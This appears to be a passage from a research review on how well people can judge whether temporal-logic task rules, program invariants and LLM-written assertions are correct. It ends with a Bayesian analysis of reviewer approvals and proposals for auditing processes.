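Mistakes may also be systematic. A person who leans toward accepting traces will cause the most errors when every wrong candidate is too permissive. In the third question, both wrong candidates allow everything the correct one allows and more, so only a rejected trace can count against them. If the tool shows a trace in which red comes on at the third step and blue never does, someone who accepts it downvotes the correct formula and upvotes one of the wrong ones. An affirmation bias, if people have one, could therefore still cause errors here, though people can at least see the behavior they are approving.

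### Faults that every candidate shares

PICK can only show differences between the candidate rules. Suppose someone asks a language model to turn "deliver the cup" into a rule for a robot and forgets to mention the wet floor. The candidates might be "eventually deliver", "deliver within ten steps" and "deliver at the next step". The traces that distinguish them differ in when the delivery happens. A tool that builds its traces from the statements in the candidates would not normally include a wet floor, so the person could judge every trace correctly and still approve a rule that allows the robot to cross it.

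Altering the candidates to mimic misconceptions doesn't fix this. The resulting rivals are useful if somebody misunderstood an operator, but changing "eventually deliver" to reflect a mistaken reading of "eventually" doesn't produce a rule about floors.

An older system, LtlTalk, shows the same problem in practice. *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) describes how it learns tasks for a simulated robot that moves over wet and dry tiles and picks up colored objects. The person types a command and demonstrates it once. LtlTalk then creates its own bad examples by counting every shortened version of the demonstration as a failure, on the assumption that people stop as soon as they have finished and do nothing unnecessary.

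From these examples and the words of the command, LtlTalk creates up to five candidate rules. It then searches for a starting layout and a robot path that together satisfy one of the two highest-ranked rules but not the other. The search favors short paths and simple layouts to make the judgment easy.

In one LtlTalk example, the command is to take one red item from a certain tile. The four candidate rules are to pick up one red item there, one item of any color, every red item, or every red item after first crossing a wet tile. LtlTalk shows the robot picking up a green triangle, and the person rejects it, which rules out "any color". LtlTalk then shows the robot crossing only dry tiles and taking one of two red items. The person accepts, which eliminates both candidates that require every red item. Two answers are enough because LtlTalk treats each answer as certain, whereas PICK allows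 for mistaken answers.

Gavran and colleagues evaluated the system on ten tasks, with five runs each. It recovered the intended rule in 38 of the 50 runs after an average of 2.4 questions. Before any questions, the intended rule ranked first in only 15 runs. Without the assumption that people stop when they have finished, the system found the intended rule in only 16 runs. They report no study with people, so the results show that correct answers can identify a rule, but not that users would give correct answers.

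In one failure, the command was to get one item from each of two tiles, in either order. Even with settings that allowed longer formulas, LtlTalk produced a rule that required the first tile before the second. A single demonstration has to visit one tile first, and all the candidate rules fit that demonstration, but the correct rule wasn't among them. LtlTalk recovered the correct rule when given a second demonstration. A path visiting the tiles in the opposite order would have shown the error, but none of the candidates gave the system a reason to show that path over others.

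LtlTalk's preference for simple layouts makes examples easier to judge, but layouts with few objects also leave out incidental things that might remind someone of a condition they forgot to state. It would help to add a few traces that vary things the candidates don't mention, such as the state of the floor or whether a bystander is present. Neither PICK nor LtlTalk does this systematically, although PICK lets people add examples and edit the ones it shows.

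### Larger sets of candidates

A program can also reduce the risk of missing the correct rule by considering far more candidates. Roy and Huang's program keeps every formula that fits the answers so far, up to a size limit, which can require searching through as many as 5.1 million formulas. At each step, it compares its current best formula with a rival and asks for a judgment on a trace where they differ. If no such trace exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, so it discards the rival without asking.

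When the program continued until no distinguishable rival remained, it found all 36 target rules. On average, it needed 10 initial examples and 6.2 further questions when any trace was allowed, or 2.5 when the traces had to be possible in a particular simulated world. When it stopped after finding no difference from the three highest-ranked rivals, it often missed the target, including in 135 of 320 runs in the simulated worlds.

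Random tests rarely caught those errors. Sixty random behaviors per rule exposed three of the 135 wrong results, and 300 behaviors exposed 21. The wrong rules gave the same verdicts as the right ones on almost everything a randomly moving agent did. Only a deliberate search for behaviors on which the two rules differed exposed the errors reliably.

These results assume a person who never makes a mistake. The simulated teacher answered by checking the target formula, and one wrong answer would permanently remove the correct rule. Someone who misjudged one trace in 20 would have a 44% chance of judging 16 traces without an error. Roy and Huang also set the search's size limit just above the target formula's size, and the search can only build formulas from the basic statements it is given. If "wet" isn't one of those statements, none of the millions of candidates will mention the wet floor.

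### Other tests with people

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, 27 people each taught a real robot arm to set a dinner table. They gave two demonstrations, then accepted or rejected three performances by the robot. The robot chose performances whose acceptability was most uncertain. For example, if it was unclear whether the plate had to go down before the bowl, the robot would put down only the bowl.

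In every case, the robot then set the table correctly in three test runs. But the intended formula was the most likely one for only 14 of the 21 people who taught the first task, and for 2 of the 6 who taught the second. In another six cases, the most likely formula differed from the intended one by a single condition. The tasks allowed a robot with the wrong rule to behave correctly. In the second task, for example, the fork and knife were optional, so a robot that wrongly treated them as required would still set an acceptable table.

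In a simulation in the same paper, a learner that asked about uncertain cases ended closer to the intended rule than one given the same number of examples, all of them correct demonstrations. The second learner was about as confident, however. The paper suggests that repeated similar demonstrations led it to favor rules that were too strict.

Among work from 2025 and 2026, PICK's LTL study appears to be the only one that measured whether people reach the right temporal rule by judging example behaviors. Roy and Huang leave human users and mistaken answers to future work. Ye and Yin had people work with English text instead, as did Fang and colleagues. In Fang and colleagues' study, when several people clarified the same requirement, the resulting formulas matched in 87.2% of pairs. That shows agreement among people who started from the same text, but they could all have overlooked the same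 condition.

The method is also untested on rules over measured quantities. Prasad and colleagues say that examples must be small and easy to judge, and they left out database queries partly because people struggle to tell whether a table of results is right. A path on a map should meet that requirement, so a capture-the-flag rule would be a natural next test. The pedestrian formula would be much harder, because two versions of it could differ on a trace in which one sensor reading crosses 1.69 at a single step, and a person reading the numbers couldn't tell whether somebody was crossing the road. They would need a video of the same moment, which a program that computes traces from formulas can't supply.

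## Programmers judging machine-generated program rules, and errors found in working specifications

In the capture-the-flag and colored-light experiments, people wrote the rules that participants judged. Rules inferred by a program may have different faults. The closest evidence comes from software engineering, where people have judged machine-inferred rules about programs since at least 2002. Programmers call such a rule an invariant, a statement that should be true whenever a program reaches a certain point. For example, a stack should not be empty just after an item goes onto it.

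Daikon, a widely studied tool for generating program rules, records many runs of a program and reports statements that were true in all of them. Like a program that learns a task rule from demonstrations, it can report a statement that fits every recorded run but is false in other runs.

### Sorting invariants inferred from program runs

In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues asked 30 students at two South Korean universities to sort Daikon's invariants into correct and incorrect ones. Each student got one Java class, which implemented a stack, a matrix or a polynomial. Daikon had produced between 84 and 127 invariants per class from 1,000 random tests, and 65% to 83% of them were correct. To determine which were correct, the researchers checked each invariant against 100,000 more random tests and 24 hours of tests from a program they wrote to find violations.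 Three of the researchers then examined the invariants that no test had violated by hand.

The students first wrote five invariants of their own to get to know the code. They then marked the generated ones on paper, with the code in front of them. The table shows the average share of invariants they misjudged.

| Class and university | Errors on correct invariants | Errors on incorrect invariants |
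|---|---|---|
| Stack, KAIST | 9% | 45% |
| Matrix, KAIST | 24% | 26% |
| Polynomial, KAIST | 29% | 54% |
| Stack, Kyungpook | 26% | 59% |
| Matrix, Kyungpook | 31% | 40% |
| Polynomial, Kyungpook | 32% | 45% |

Each row represents only three to seven students, but errors were more common on incorrect invariants in every row, and the difference was significant at both universities (p = 0.038 and p = 0.004). Haste may explain some of the errors, because the students had only about 25 to 40 seconds per invariant. Their tendency to accept invariants was also reasonable, since most of the invariants were correct. But the students didn't approve everything. They rejected up to a third of the correct invariants, which surprised Staats and colleagues.

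Grades, programming experience, confidence and the length of an invariant each had a correlation of no more than 0.3 with how well people did. The invariants that nearly everyone misjudged involved unusual cases. For example, one of Daikon's invariants for the stack was that the method for reading the top item returns null, Java's value for "nothing", exactly when the stack is empty. But a program can put a null on the stack, and the method then returns null even though the stack isn't empty.

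Staats and colleagues told students to assume the program was correct as written, so they counted it as an error if a student thought that nobody should put a null on a stack, though that view might be reasonable. The students therefore had to work out what the code does, whereas a person validating a robot's rule has to decide what they want.

"Incorrect" also meant nearly the opposite of what it meant in the capture-the-flag experiment. An invariant was incorrect if it was too strict, meaning that some run of the program broke it. A uselessly loose invariant, such as "the stack never holds fewer than zero items", would count as correct. To reject a bad rule, though, people in both kinds of study had to think of a behavior that nobody had pointed out. They did worse on bad rules than on good ones both here, where the bad rules forbade too much, and in the 2023 capture-the-flag experiment,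 where most of the difficulty came from rules that allowed too much.

Earlier work had suggested that people could easily tell correct invariants from incorrect ones. Nimmer and Ernst (2002) found that small sets of tests captured nearly all the program behavior that one type of automatic checking required. In a separate experiment, they had 33 people verify three small programs, and deliberately gave Daikon poor tests. According to Staats and colleagues, Daikon made success more likely on two of the three programs, and people usually found it easy to remove incorrect invariants.

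Those people had ESC/Java, a tool that checks statements against the program's code, while the 2012 students had only paper. No tool can check a temporal rule against an intent that nobody has written down, so a person reviewing the rule is in much the same position as the students.

Newer tools still require this judgment. According to *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026), a paper on a tool called Oca, both Oca and Daikon can report invariants that were true only in the observed runs. For the paper, reviewers judged by hand whether each of 100 invariants followed from the code and the programmer's evident intent.

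### Assertions written by language models

Language models now write such rules directly from a description of what a program should do. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each person saw ten short functions, all with a description and an assertion, which is a line of code that raises an error if the function's output fails a test. OpenAI models wrote the assertions, and about half were incorrect, meaning they would raise an error on some correct output.

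The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took 123 seconds on average to catch an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted accuracy.

The widest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion computed the answer from the first list but kept the repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right output is [1], but the assertion required [1, 1]. Of the people who saw this assertion, 10% noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion approved it.

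But that "correct" assertion has the same gap as the specification Lahiri criticized for a similar function, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The study's definition of "correct" excluded assertions that were too strict, but not ones that were too loose. Kaufman and Murali asked about looseness separately by having people rate how completely each assertion captured the function's behavior. For the correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of planted bugs the assertion could catch. Kaufman and Murali take this as a sign that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness. If so, that sense is weak, which matters because a missing condition is the error that would let a robot cross the wet floor.

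The study also included a test similar to the missing experiment on paraphrases of temporal rules. Some assertions came with an English comment that matched the assertion exactly, left out a condition, added one, or did both. Even exact comments didn't significantly improve accuracy. Comments that left out a condition made people less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than they were with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). A paraphrase of a temporal rule could well have the same effect, though these participants could read the code, and many reviewers of temporal rules can't read the formula.

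In a follow-up, ten developers thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They often compared the assertion with the function part by part. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example that broke it, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault. People who don't suspect a fault may therefore never look for a counterexample. Part-by-part comparison would also be harder for a rule inferred from demonstrations, because there may be no written description to compare it with.

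### Judging tests instead of code

A programmer can also judge what a program should do in one particular case, much as a person judges a trace in PICK. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, gave 15 programmers three tasks with five programs each. A language model had written four of the five, all with bugs, and the correct one came from a standard set of coding problems. Each person did one task with each of three assistants:

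| What the assistant did | Average success |
|---|---|
| Showed all five programs at once | 40% |
| First showed two tests, and asked whether each should pass or fail | 84% |
| First showed two test inputs, and asked for the right output | 64% |

The last two assistants used the answers to discard programs before showing the rest. Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. People also reported less mental effort with both test-based assistants, and took no longer overall. Discarding one or two programs probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, because people still had to choose among three or four. They may also have learned which details to look for by thinking about the tests.

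Fakhoury and colleagues chose tests that each exposed at least one buggy program, and they included the right program in every set. These conditions are favorable, like those in PICK's LTL study, where a correct formula was always among the candidates. A wrong answer about a test immediately discarded the right program, whereas PICK allows one mistake.

People found it harder to supply a program's output than to judge a proposed one. One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, missing from a sorted list. For the list [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone agreed when the assistant proposed the right answer, 0. When people had to supply the answer themselves, half of them said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught the mistake if the assistant had proposed 3. So a reviewer who accepts a trace proposed by a program may be partly following the proposal, and tools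 should include traces that the reviewer ought to reject.

### Faults in temporal rules that engineers and other users wrote

Hardware engineers have checked designs against temporal logic rules for decades and have found faults in both. In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically about 20% of formulas were vacuously true in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They said this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule or the model of the design's environment. Both claims came from their general experience, not a published count. "Always" seems too strong, because Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, cite later studies in which engineers did not consider every such case a problem.

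Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, examined timed rules that 30 people had made with a graphical tool. Twenty of the people were from a university and had little or no experience with requirements, and ten were from industry and had some. They made the rules from English requirements for a car. One requirement was that the car's speed should go over 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and stay there for 20 seconds.

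Dokhanchi and colleagues ran three automatic checks on 87 of the resulting rules. Five were impossible to satisfy or impossible to violate. Nine contained a redundant part, and another five contained a detail that had no effect on what the rule allowed. The other 68 passed.

One of the rules for the speed requirement was F[0,30](*speed* > 100 → G[0,20] *speed* > 100). Every possible drive satisfies it, even that of a parked car. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment because its condition is false. Otherwise, the speed is above 100 for the first 20 seconds, so the implication is true at the start. In a separate survey, a user with a background in formal logic gave the same formula.

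The checks can show that something is odd without showing what to change. Another requirement was that at every point in the first 40 seconds, the speed should go over 100 within the next 10 seconds. One user joined two conditions with "and":

- G[0,40](*speed* > 100)
- G[0,40] F[0,10](*speed* > 100)

The program correctly reported that the lower condition was redundant, because a car that is always above 100 also satisfies it. But the lower condition is the one that matches the requirement, so a user who deleted it would keep a rule that is much too strict.

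Passing the checks doesn't show that a rule is right, either. For the requirement about staying above 100 for 20 seconds, the rule F[0,30](*speed* > 100) would pass all three, even though it leaves out the 20 seconds. Dokhanchi and colleagues say that their method finds only some logical faults. Redundant rules can also be correct, so the number of wrong rules could be higher or lower than the 19 flagged out of 87. The checks are still worth running before anyone reviews a rule, because they don't require knowing what the rule was meant to say, though one of them took about 11 hours on a single formula.

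### Rules inferred from a person's own demonstrations

No published study appears to have asked people to demonstrate a task, shown them the temporal rule a program inferred, and measured whether they could tell if the rule was right. In the dinner-table experiment, people taught a robot by demonstration, but the researchers chose the tasks, and these people judged the robot's performances rather than its rule. Cuellar and colleagues inferred rules from boxes that people arranged, but those rules had no time operators. Ye and Yin's participants judged machine-written temporal rules, but the rules came from English instructions.

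The studies of programmers suggest that people could do badly on such a test. Daikon's rule about the stack was wrong only in a case that the recorded runs had not ruled out, and nearly everyone misjudged it. But the programmers were judging unfamiliar code, and people might do better on a task they had just demonstrated.

Researchers would also need to know which verdicts were correct, which is harder when the rule is supposed to match the participant's own intent. Staats and colleagues could test an invariant against the program, and Siu and colleagues could compute who won the game. With a participant's own task, researchers would have to find out what the person wanted without relying on their verdict on the rule. They could, for instance, have the person judge a varied set of traces beforehand, though those judgments would also contain mistakes.

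## What a reviewer's approval says about whether a rule is right

Until somebody runs that experiment, the capture-the-flag results are the closest guide to how often people judge a whole temporal rule correctly. But after a review, a developer needs to know how likely an approved rule is to be correct, and an accuracy figure doesn't directly measure that.

### From accuracy to evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the answer from three numbers. Let p be the share of rules that are correct before anybody reviews them, a the share of correct rules that the reviewer approves, and b the share of wrong rules that the reviewer approves. The probability that an approved rule is correct is

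p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Reviewers in the 2024 experiment were right 65% of the time on average. A reviewer with that accuracy on both correct and wrong rules would approve 65% of the correct rules and 35% of the wrong ones. If half of the program's rules are correct, an approved rule has a 65% chance of being correct. If 80% are correct, the chance is 88%.

In the second case, the reviewer approves 52 of the 80 correct rules and 7 of the 20 wrong ones, so about one approved rule in eight is wrong. The reviewer also rejects 28 correct rules and 13 wrong ones, so a developer who discards every rejected rule loses more than two correct rules for each wrong one removed.

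How strongly an approval supports a rule depends only on the ratio of a, the chance that the reviewer approves a correct rule, to b, the chance that they approve an incorrect one. A reviewer who approves everything has a ratio of 1, so their approval is no evidence that a rule is correct, even though they will be right 80% of the time if 80% of the rules are correct.

| Reviewer | Approves correct rules | Approves wrong rules | A 50% chance becomes | An 80% chance becomes |
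|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on both kinds | 65% | 35% | 65% | 88% |
| Leans toward approval (invented figures) | 70% | 60% | 54% | 82% |
| Programmers judging Python assertions | 74% | 51% | 59% | 85% |
| Good enough to reach 95% from 80% | 95% | 20% | 83% | 95% |

The second row illustrates an affirmation bias. Siu and colleagues found such a bias but don't report how often people approved wrong rules, so nobody can calculate the real ratio from their paper. The third row uses the rates Kaufman and Murali measured for short pieces of code, not for temporal rules.

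A starting figure of 80% is plausible for some programs, since the six language models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested wrote correct formulas between 63% and 83% of the time. Reviewers in the field will rarely know the starting figure, and Siu and colleagues expect them to rely more on particular cases they remember.

### Adding reviewers

If five reviewers are each right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right about 76% of the time. Majority approval would raise the chance that a rule is right from 80% to 93%. Getting the majority to 95% accuracy would take nearly 30 reviewers.

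Developers could instead require all five reviewers to approve a rule. About 99% of approved rules would then be correct, again assuming that 80% were correct before review, but the panel would reject 88% of the correct rules.

These figures are too optimistic if reviewers share a bias or a misconception. With the invented rates in the second row of the table, a majority of five would approve 68% of wrong rules, compared with 60% for one reviewer. If all five people misjudge the same rules, their majority is no more accurate than any one of them. On the hardest question in the 2024 experiment, 32% of answers were right, so the majority of five people drawn at random from a similar group would be right only about 19% of the time.

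### Four meanings of "auditable"

These numbers weaken only some versions of the claim that logical task models are auditable, because a written rule is useful to an auditor in at least four ways.

Because a written rule is a fixed record, an investigator can establish after an accident exactly which rule the robot had and who approved it. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves a similar property for a system that controls AI agents. Whenever the system approves, rejects or escalates a proposed action, it adds exactly one entry to a log. If it rejects or escalates the action, the entry names the rule responsible. The proof holds whether or not that rule is sensible.

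A program can also check a system's behavior against a rule automatically. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, describe auditing as systematically examining an AI system's past behavior against a prescribed set of properties, which they write in LTL. One example is "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed." A labeler, which can be a language model, marks which basic statements are true at each step of a log. At each step, a program then rewrites the rule to state what the remaining steps must satisfy. It reports a violation when no continuation could satisfy the rule.

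If the labels are perfect, every violation the program reports is real. In three simulated environments, the program with labels from small language models found violations at least as well as much larger models that judged the whole log themselves. But Alamdari and colleagues used the same program's output with perfect labels as the correct answers, while the language-model judges worked from English descriptions. If a formula had mistranslated its English constraint, the formula would still have counted as right, and a judge that followed the English would have been marked wrong where the two differed.

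The same thing would happen in an audit, where a log of the robot crossing the wet floor to deliver the cup would satisfy the rule "eventually deliver". This matters beyond robotics because the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on language models.

Because a rule has an exact meaning, an auditor can also use a computer to answer questions about it, such as whether it lets the robot cross the wet floor before delivering. The answer is reliable, but somebody has to think of the question or judge the example that the computer produces. In the limited testing so far, novices who judged examples with PICK reached the right formula 56% of the time.

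To find out whether a clause influenced a trained agent, an auditor might naturally weaken the clause, train a second agent and compare the two. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can mislead when the reward depends only on satisfying the rule. For example, an agent that always delivers without first crossing the wet floor earns the highest possible reward under both "not wet until deliver" and "eventually deliver". If the two agents behave differently, training may simply have settled on different policies from the same set of best ones. Bacchiani also screened 4,526 parts of 173 published task rules and found only 631 that could be weakened in a meaningful test.

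Finally, a person can read the rule to check whether it is right. Papers that call rules interpretable often rely on this use, which is the one the capture-the-flag experiments tested. The experiments' results don't make a rule less useful as a record or as a target for automatic checking. But a log of compliance with a wrong rule can make a system look safer than it is, so those uses still depend on someone finding out whether the rule is right.

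### The case for logical rules

Defenders of logical rules can accept these figures and still argue that reviews would go better in practice. Their best argument is that, because the rules have exact meanings, a program can search for behavior that a reviewer wouldn't think of. Hurley and colleagues propose showing reviewers such edge cases. Researchers have only partly tested this. PICK's results are encouraging, but nobody has repeated the capture-the-flag experiments with computed losing paths.

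Showing people a counterexample may also help less than expected. Chechik and colleagues summarize a talk by Alcino Cunha about a large study of students learning the modeling language Alloy on a website that draws a counterexample when a student's specification is wrong. Cunha and his co-workers compared this with other kinds of hints and found that none of them affected how much students retained. Only pointing to the exact location of the error improved immediate performance. However, the students had to repair a specification, while a reviewer may only need to reject one.

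A tool can also rewrite a formula into an equivalent one that is easier to read. Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin, whose work the same seminar report summarizes, tested 181 people on formulas without time operators. Removing "not" symbols and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped most. In a follow-up with 57 people, they found strong evidence that an automatic rewriting program improved comprehension. Formal notation allows this benefit because a computer can confirm that the old and new formulas mean the same thing, but that also means the new formula will still lack any condition missing from the old one.

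Language models might also supply the edge cases. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) sets out to measure how well GPT-5 and other models write test cases that expose wrong formalizations of English requirements. The results would show whether the models can produce useful cases, but not whether reviewers would judge those cases correctly.

Another argument is that real reviewers know their own work and have more time. Participants in the 2024 experiment who only judged rules spent about two minutes on each one. Drawing paths doubled the time without a significant gain in accuracy, so extra time alone doesn't seem to be enough. Nobody appears to have measured how much domain knowledge helps people validate temporal rules. It could matter a lot, since a nurse may think of a situation in a hospital corridor that a volunteer would not.

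Defenders also say that experts can be trained. The specialists tested so far had trained for a related skill. Chechik and colleagues report that a working group at their seminar thought validation was not taught enough. No one seems to have measured the effect of a course in finding faults, or tested the lawyers and compliance officers whom Hurley and colleagues propose as reviewers.

### Are the alternatives easier to check?

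A rule that is hard to check may still be easier to check than a neural network. That would be a strong argument for logical rules, but no study appears to have asked reviewers to find the same faults in both a temporal rule and a learned policy. Hurley and colleagues mention a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI in which people performed very poorly, even when they reported more understanding and trust. This suggests other kinds of explanation are also hard to use, but it doesn't show which is hardest.

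There is more evidence about reward functions, which score an agent's behavior during training. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which experts often wrote rewards that specified the task wrongly. The task was to keep an agent fed in a small grid where it must drink before it can eat. Of 30 experts, 25 submitted a reward that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 submitted one that worked when they were in opposite corners. Testing only the easier layout would have missed many of the faults.

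Choosing between finished reward functions is closer to a reviewer's job. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning (training by reward) did this for a version of the same food-and-water task. They saw 12 example behaviors ranked from best to worst, then picked the reward function in each pair that better matched the ranking.

Without help, the 11 specialists chose the reward function that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and six of them did no better than chance. The average for temporal rules in 2024 was also 65%, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that reward functions and temporal rules are equally hard to check. The specialists also only had to choose the better of two options, both of which could be flawed.

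In another part of the study, participants also saw a score showing how closely each reward function's ranking of the 12 behaviors agreed with the given ranking. Their accuracy was 93% with the score and 95% with the score and a chart. Six people spent longer without the score and still did worse. The score replaces a hard question about a formula with a comparison to judgments about behavior, as PICK does. However, the ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained none of the mistakes a person would make.

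Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested the same kind of score on a harder task, in which eleven practitioners adjusted eight weights in a reward function for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the target in 63% of trials when the practitioner had seen the score, and in 20% when they hadn't. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Even with the score, people adjusted the weights an average of 44 times.

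These studies suggest that reward functions are hard for specialists to check unaided. A temporal rule may well be easier to check, because a computer can search it for unwanted behavior without training an agent first, but reviewers would benefit only if they used tools that do this. Researchers could compare the two directly by giving some reviewers a temporal rule and others a reward function for the same task, planting the same faults in both, and counting how many each group caught.

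### What an audit process would need

An organization that wants to rely on approvals has to know how often its own reviewers approve correct rules and how often they approve wrong ones. It can measure both rates by mixing rules known to be correct and rules with known faults into the real ones. The faults should resemble the mistakes its inference program makes, such as a missing condition or a dropped "always".

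Quality ratings alone don't show whether reviewers can tell a right rule from a wrong one. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained graduate students rated program specifications from 1 to 5, and gave the machine-written ones about the same marks as the reference ones. This could mean that the machine-written specifications were as good, or that the raters couldn't tell the difference. Having the raters also score specifications with deliberately planted faults would help separate these explanations.

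Measuring how reliably a reviewer catches faults takes a fair number of planted faulty rules. If a reviewer catches 14 faults out of 14, we can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 20% of faults like those. Showing with the same confidence that they miss fewer than 10% would take 29 out of 29. A reviewer who catches 65% of faults would catch all 14 only about one time in 400.

The results would still need some caution. Planting faults raises the share of wrong rules that reviewers see, which may make them more watchful than usual. The faults an organization knows how to plant may also be easier to spot than ones it hasn't thought of.

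Reviewers also need to see both behaviors that a rule allows and behaviors that it forbids. A reviewer who looks only at allowed behaviors will approve the overly strict rule for the cup as readily as the correct one. The ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so the approval is no evidence that the rule isn't too strict.

Distinguishing examples are an efficient way to choose those behaviors, but someone also has to suggest things that none of the candidate rules mention. Chechik and colleagues describe how a domain expert can do this by using a language model to look for edge cases and failure scenarios. The seminar working group that discussed this method thought it a bad idea for non-experts to build domain models with a language model's help, because they can't judge the suggestions. Another group strongly rejected using language models for verification itself.

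The organization should keep every behavior that a reviewer has judged. When the program infers a new version of the rule, a computer can quickly check it against all the old judgments, and a person needs to look only at the disagreements. Even a small set can be useful if it is varied. In the food-and-water task, alignment scores based on 12 behaviors correlated highly with scores based on 1,200, although a real workplace would need many more behaviors than that task's tiny grid did.

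The organization should then record each approval with the reviewer's measured error rates, the kind of rules used to measure them, and the behaviors the reviewer saw. If a fault appears later in use, the organization can correct the error rates and find other rules that passed in the same way. All this takes far more work than having someone read a formula. Pamela Zave, who has built and validated many formal models, told the seminar that 62% of the code in her model of network architecture is strictly for validation.
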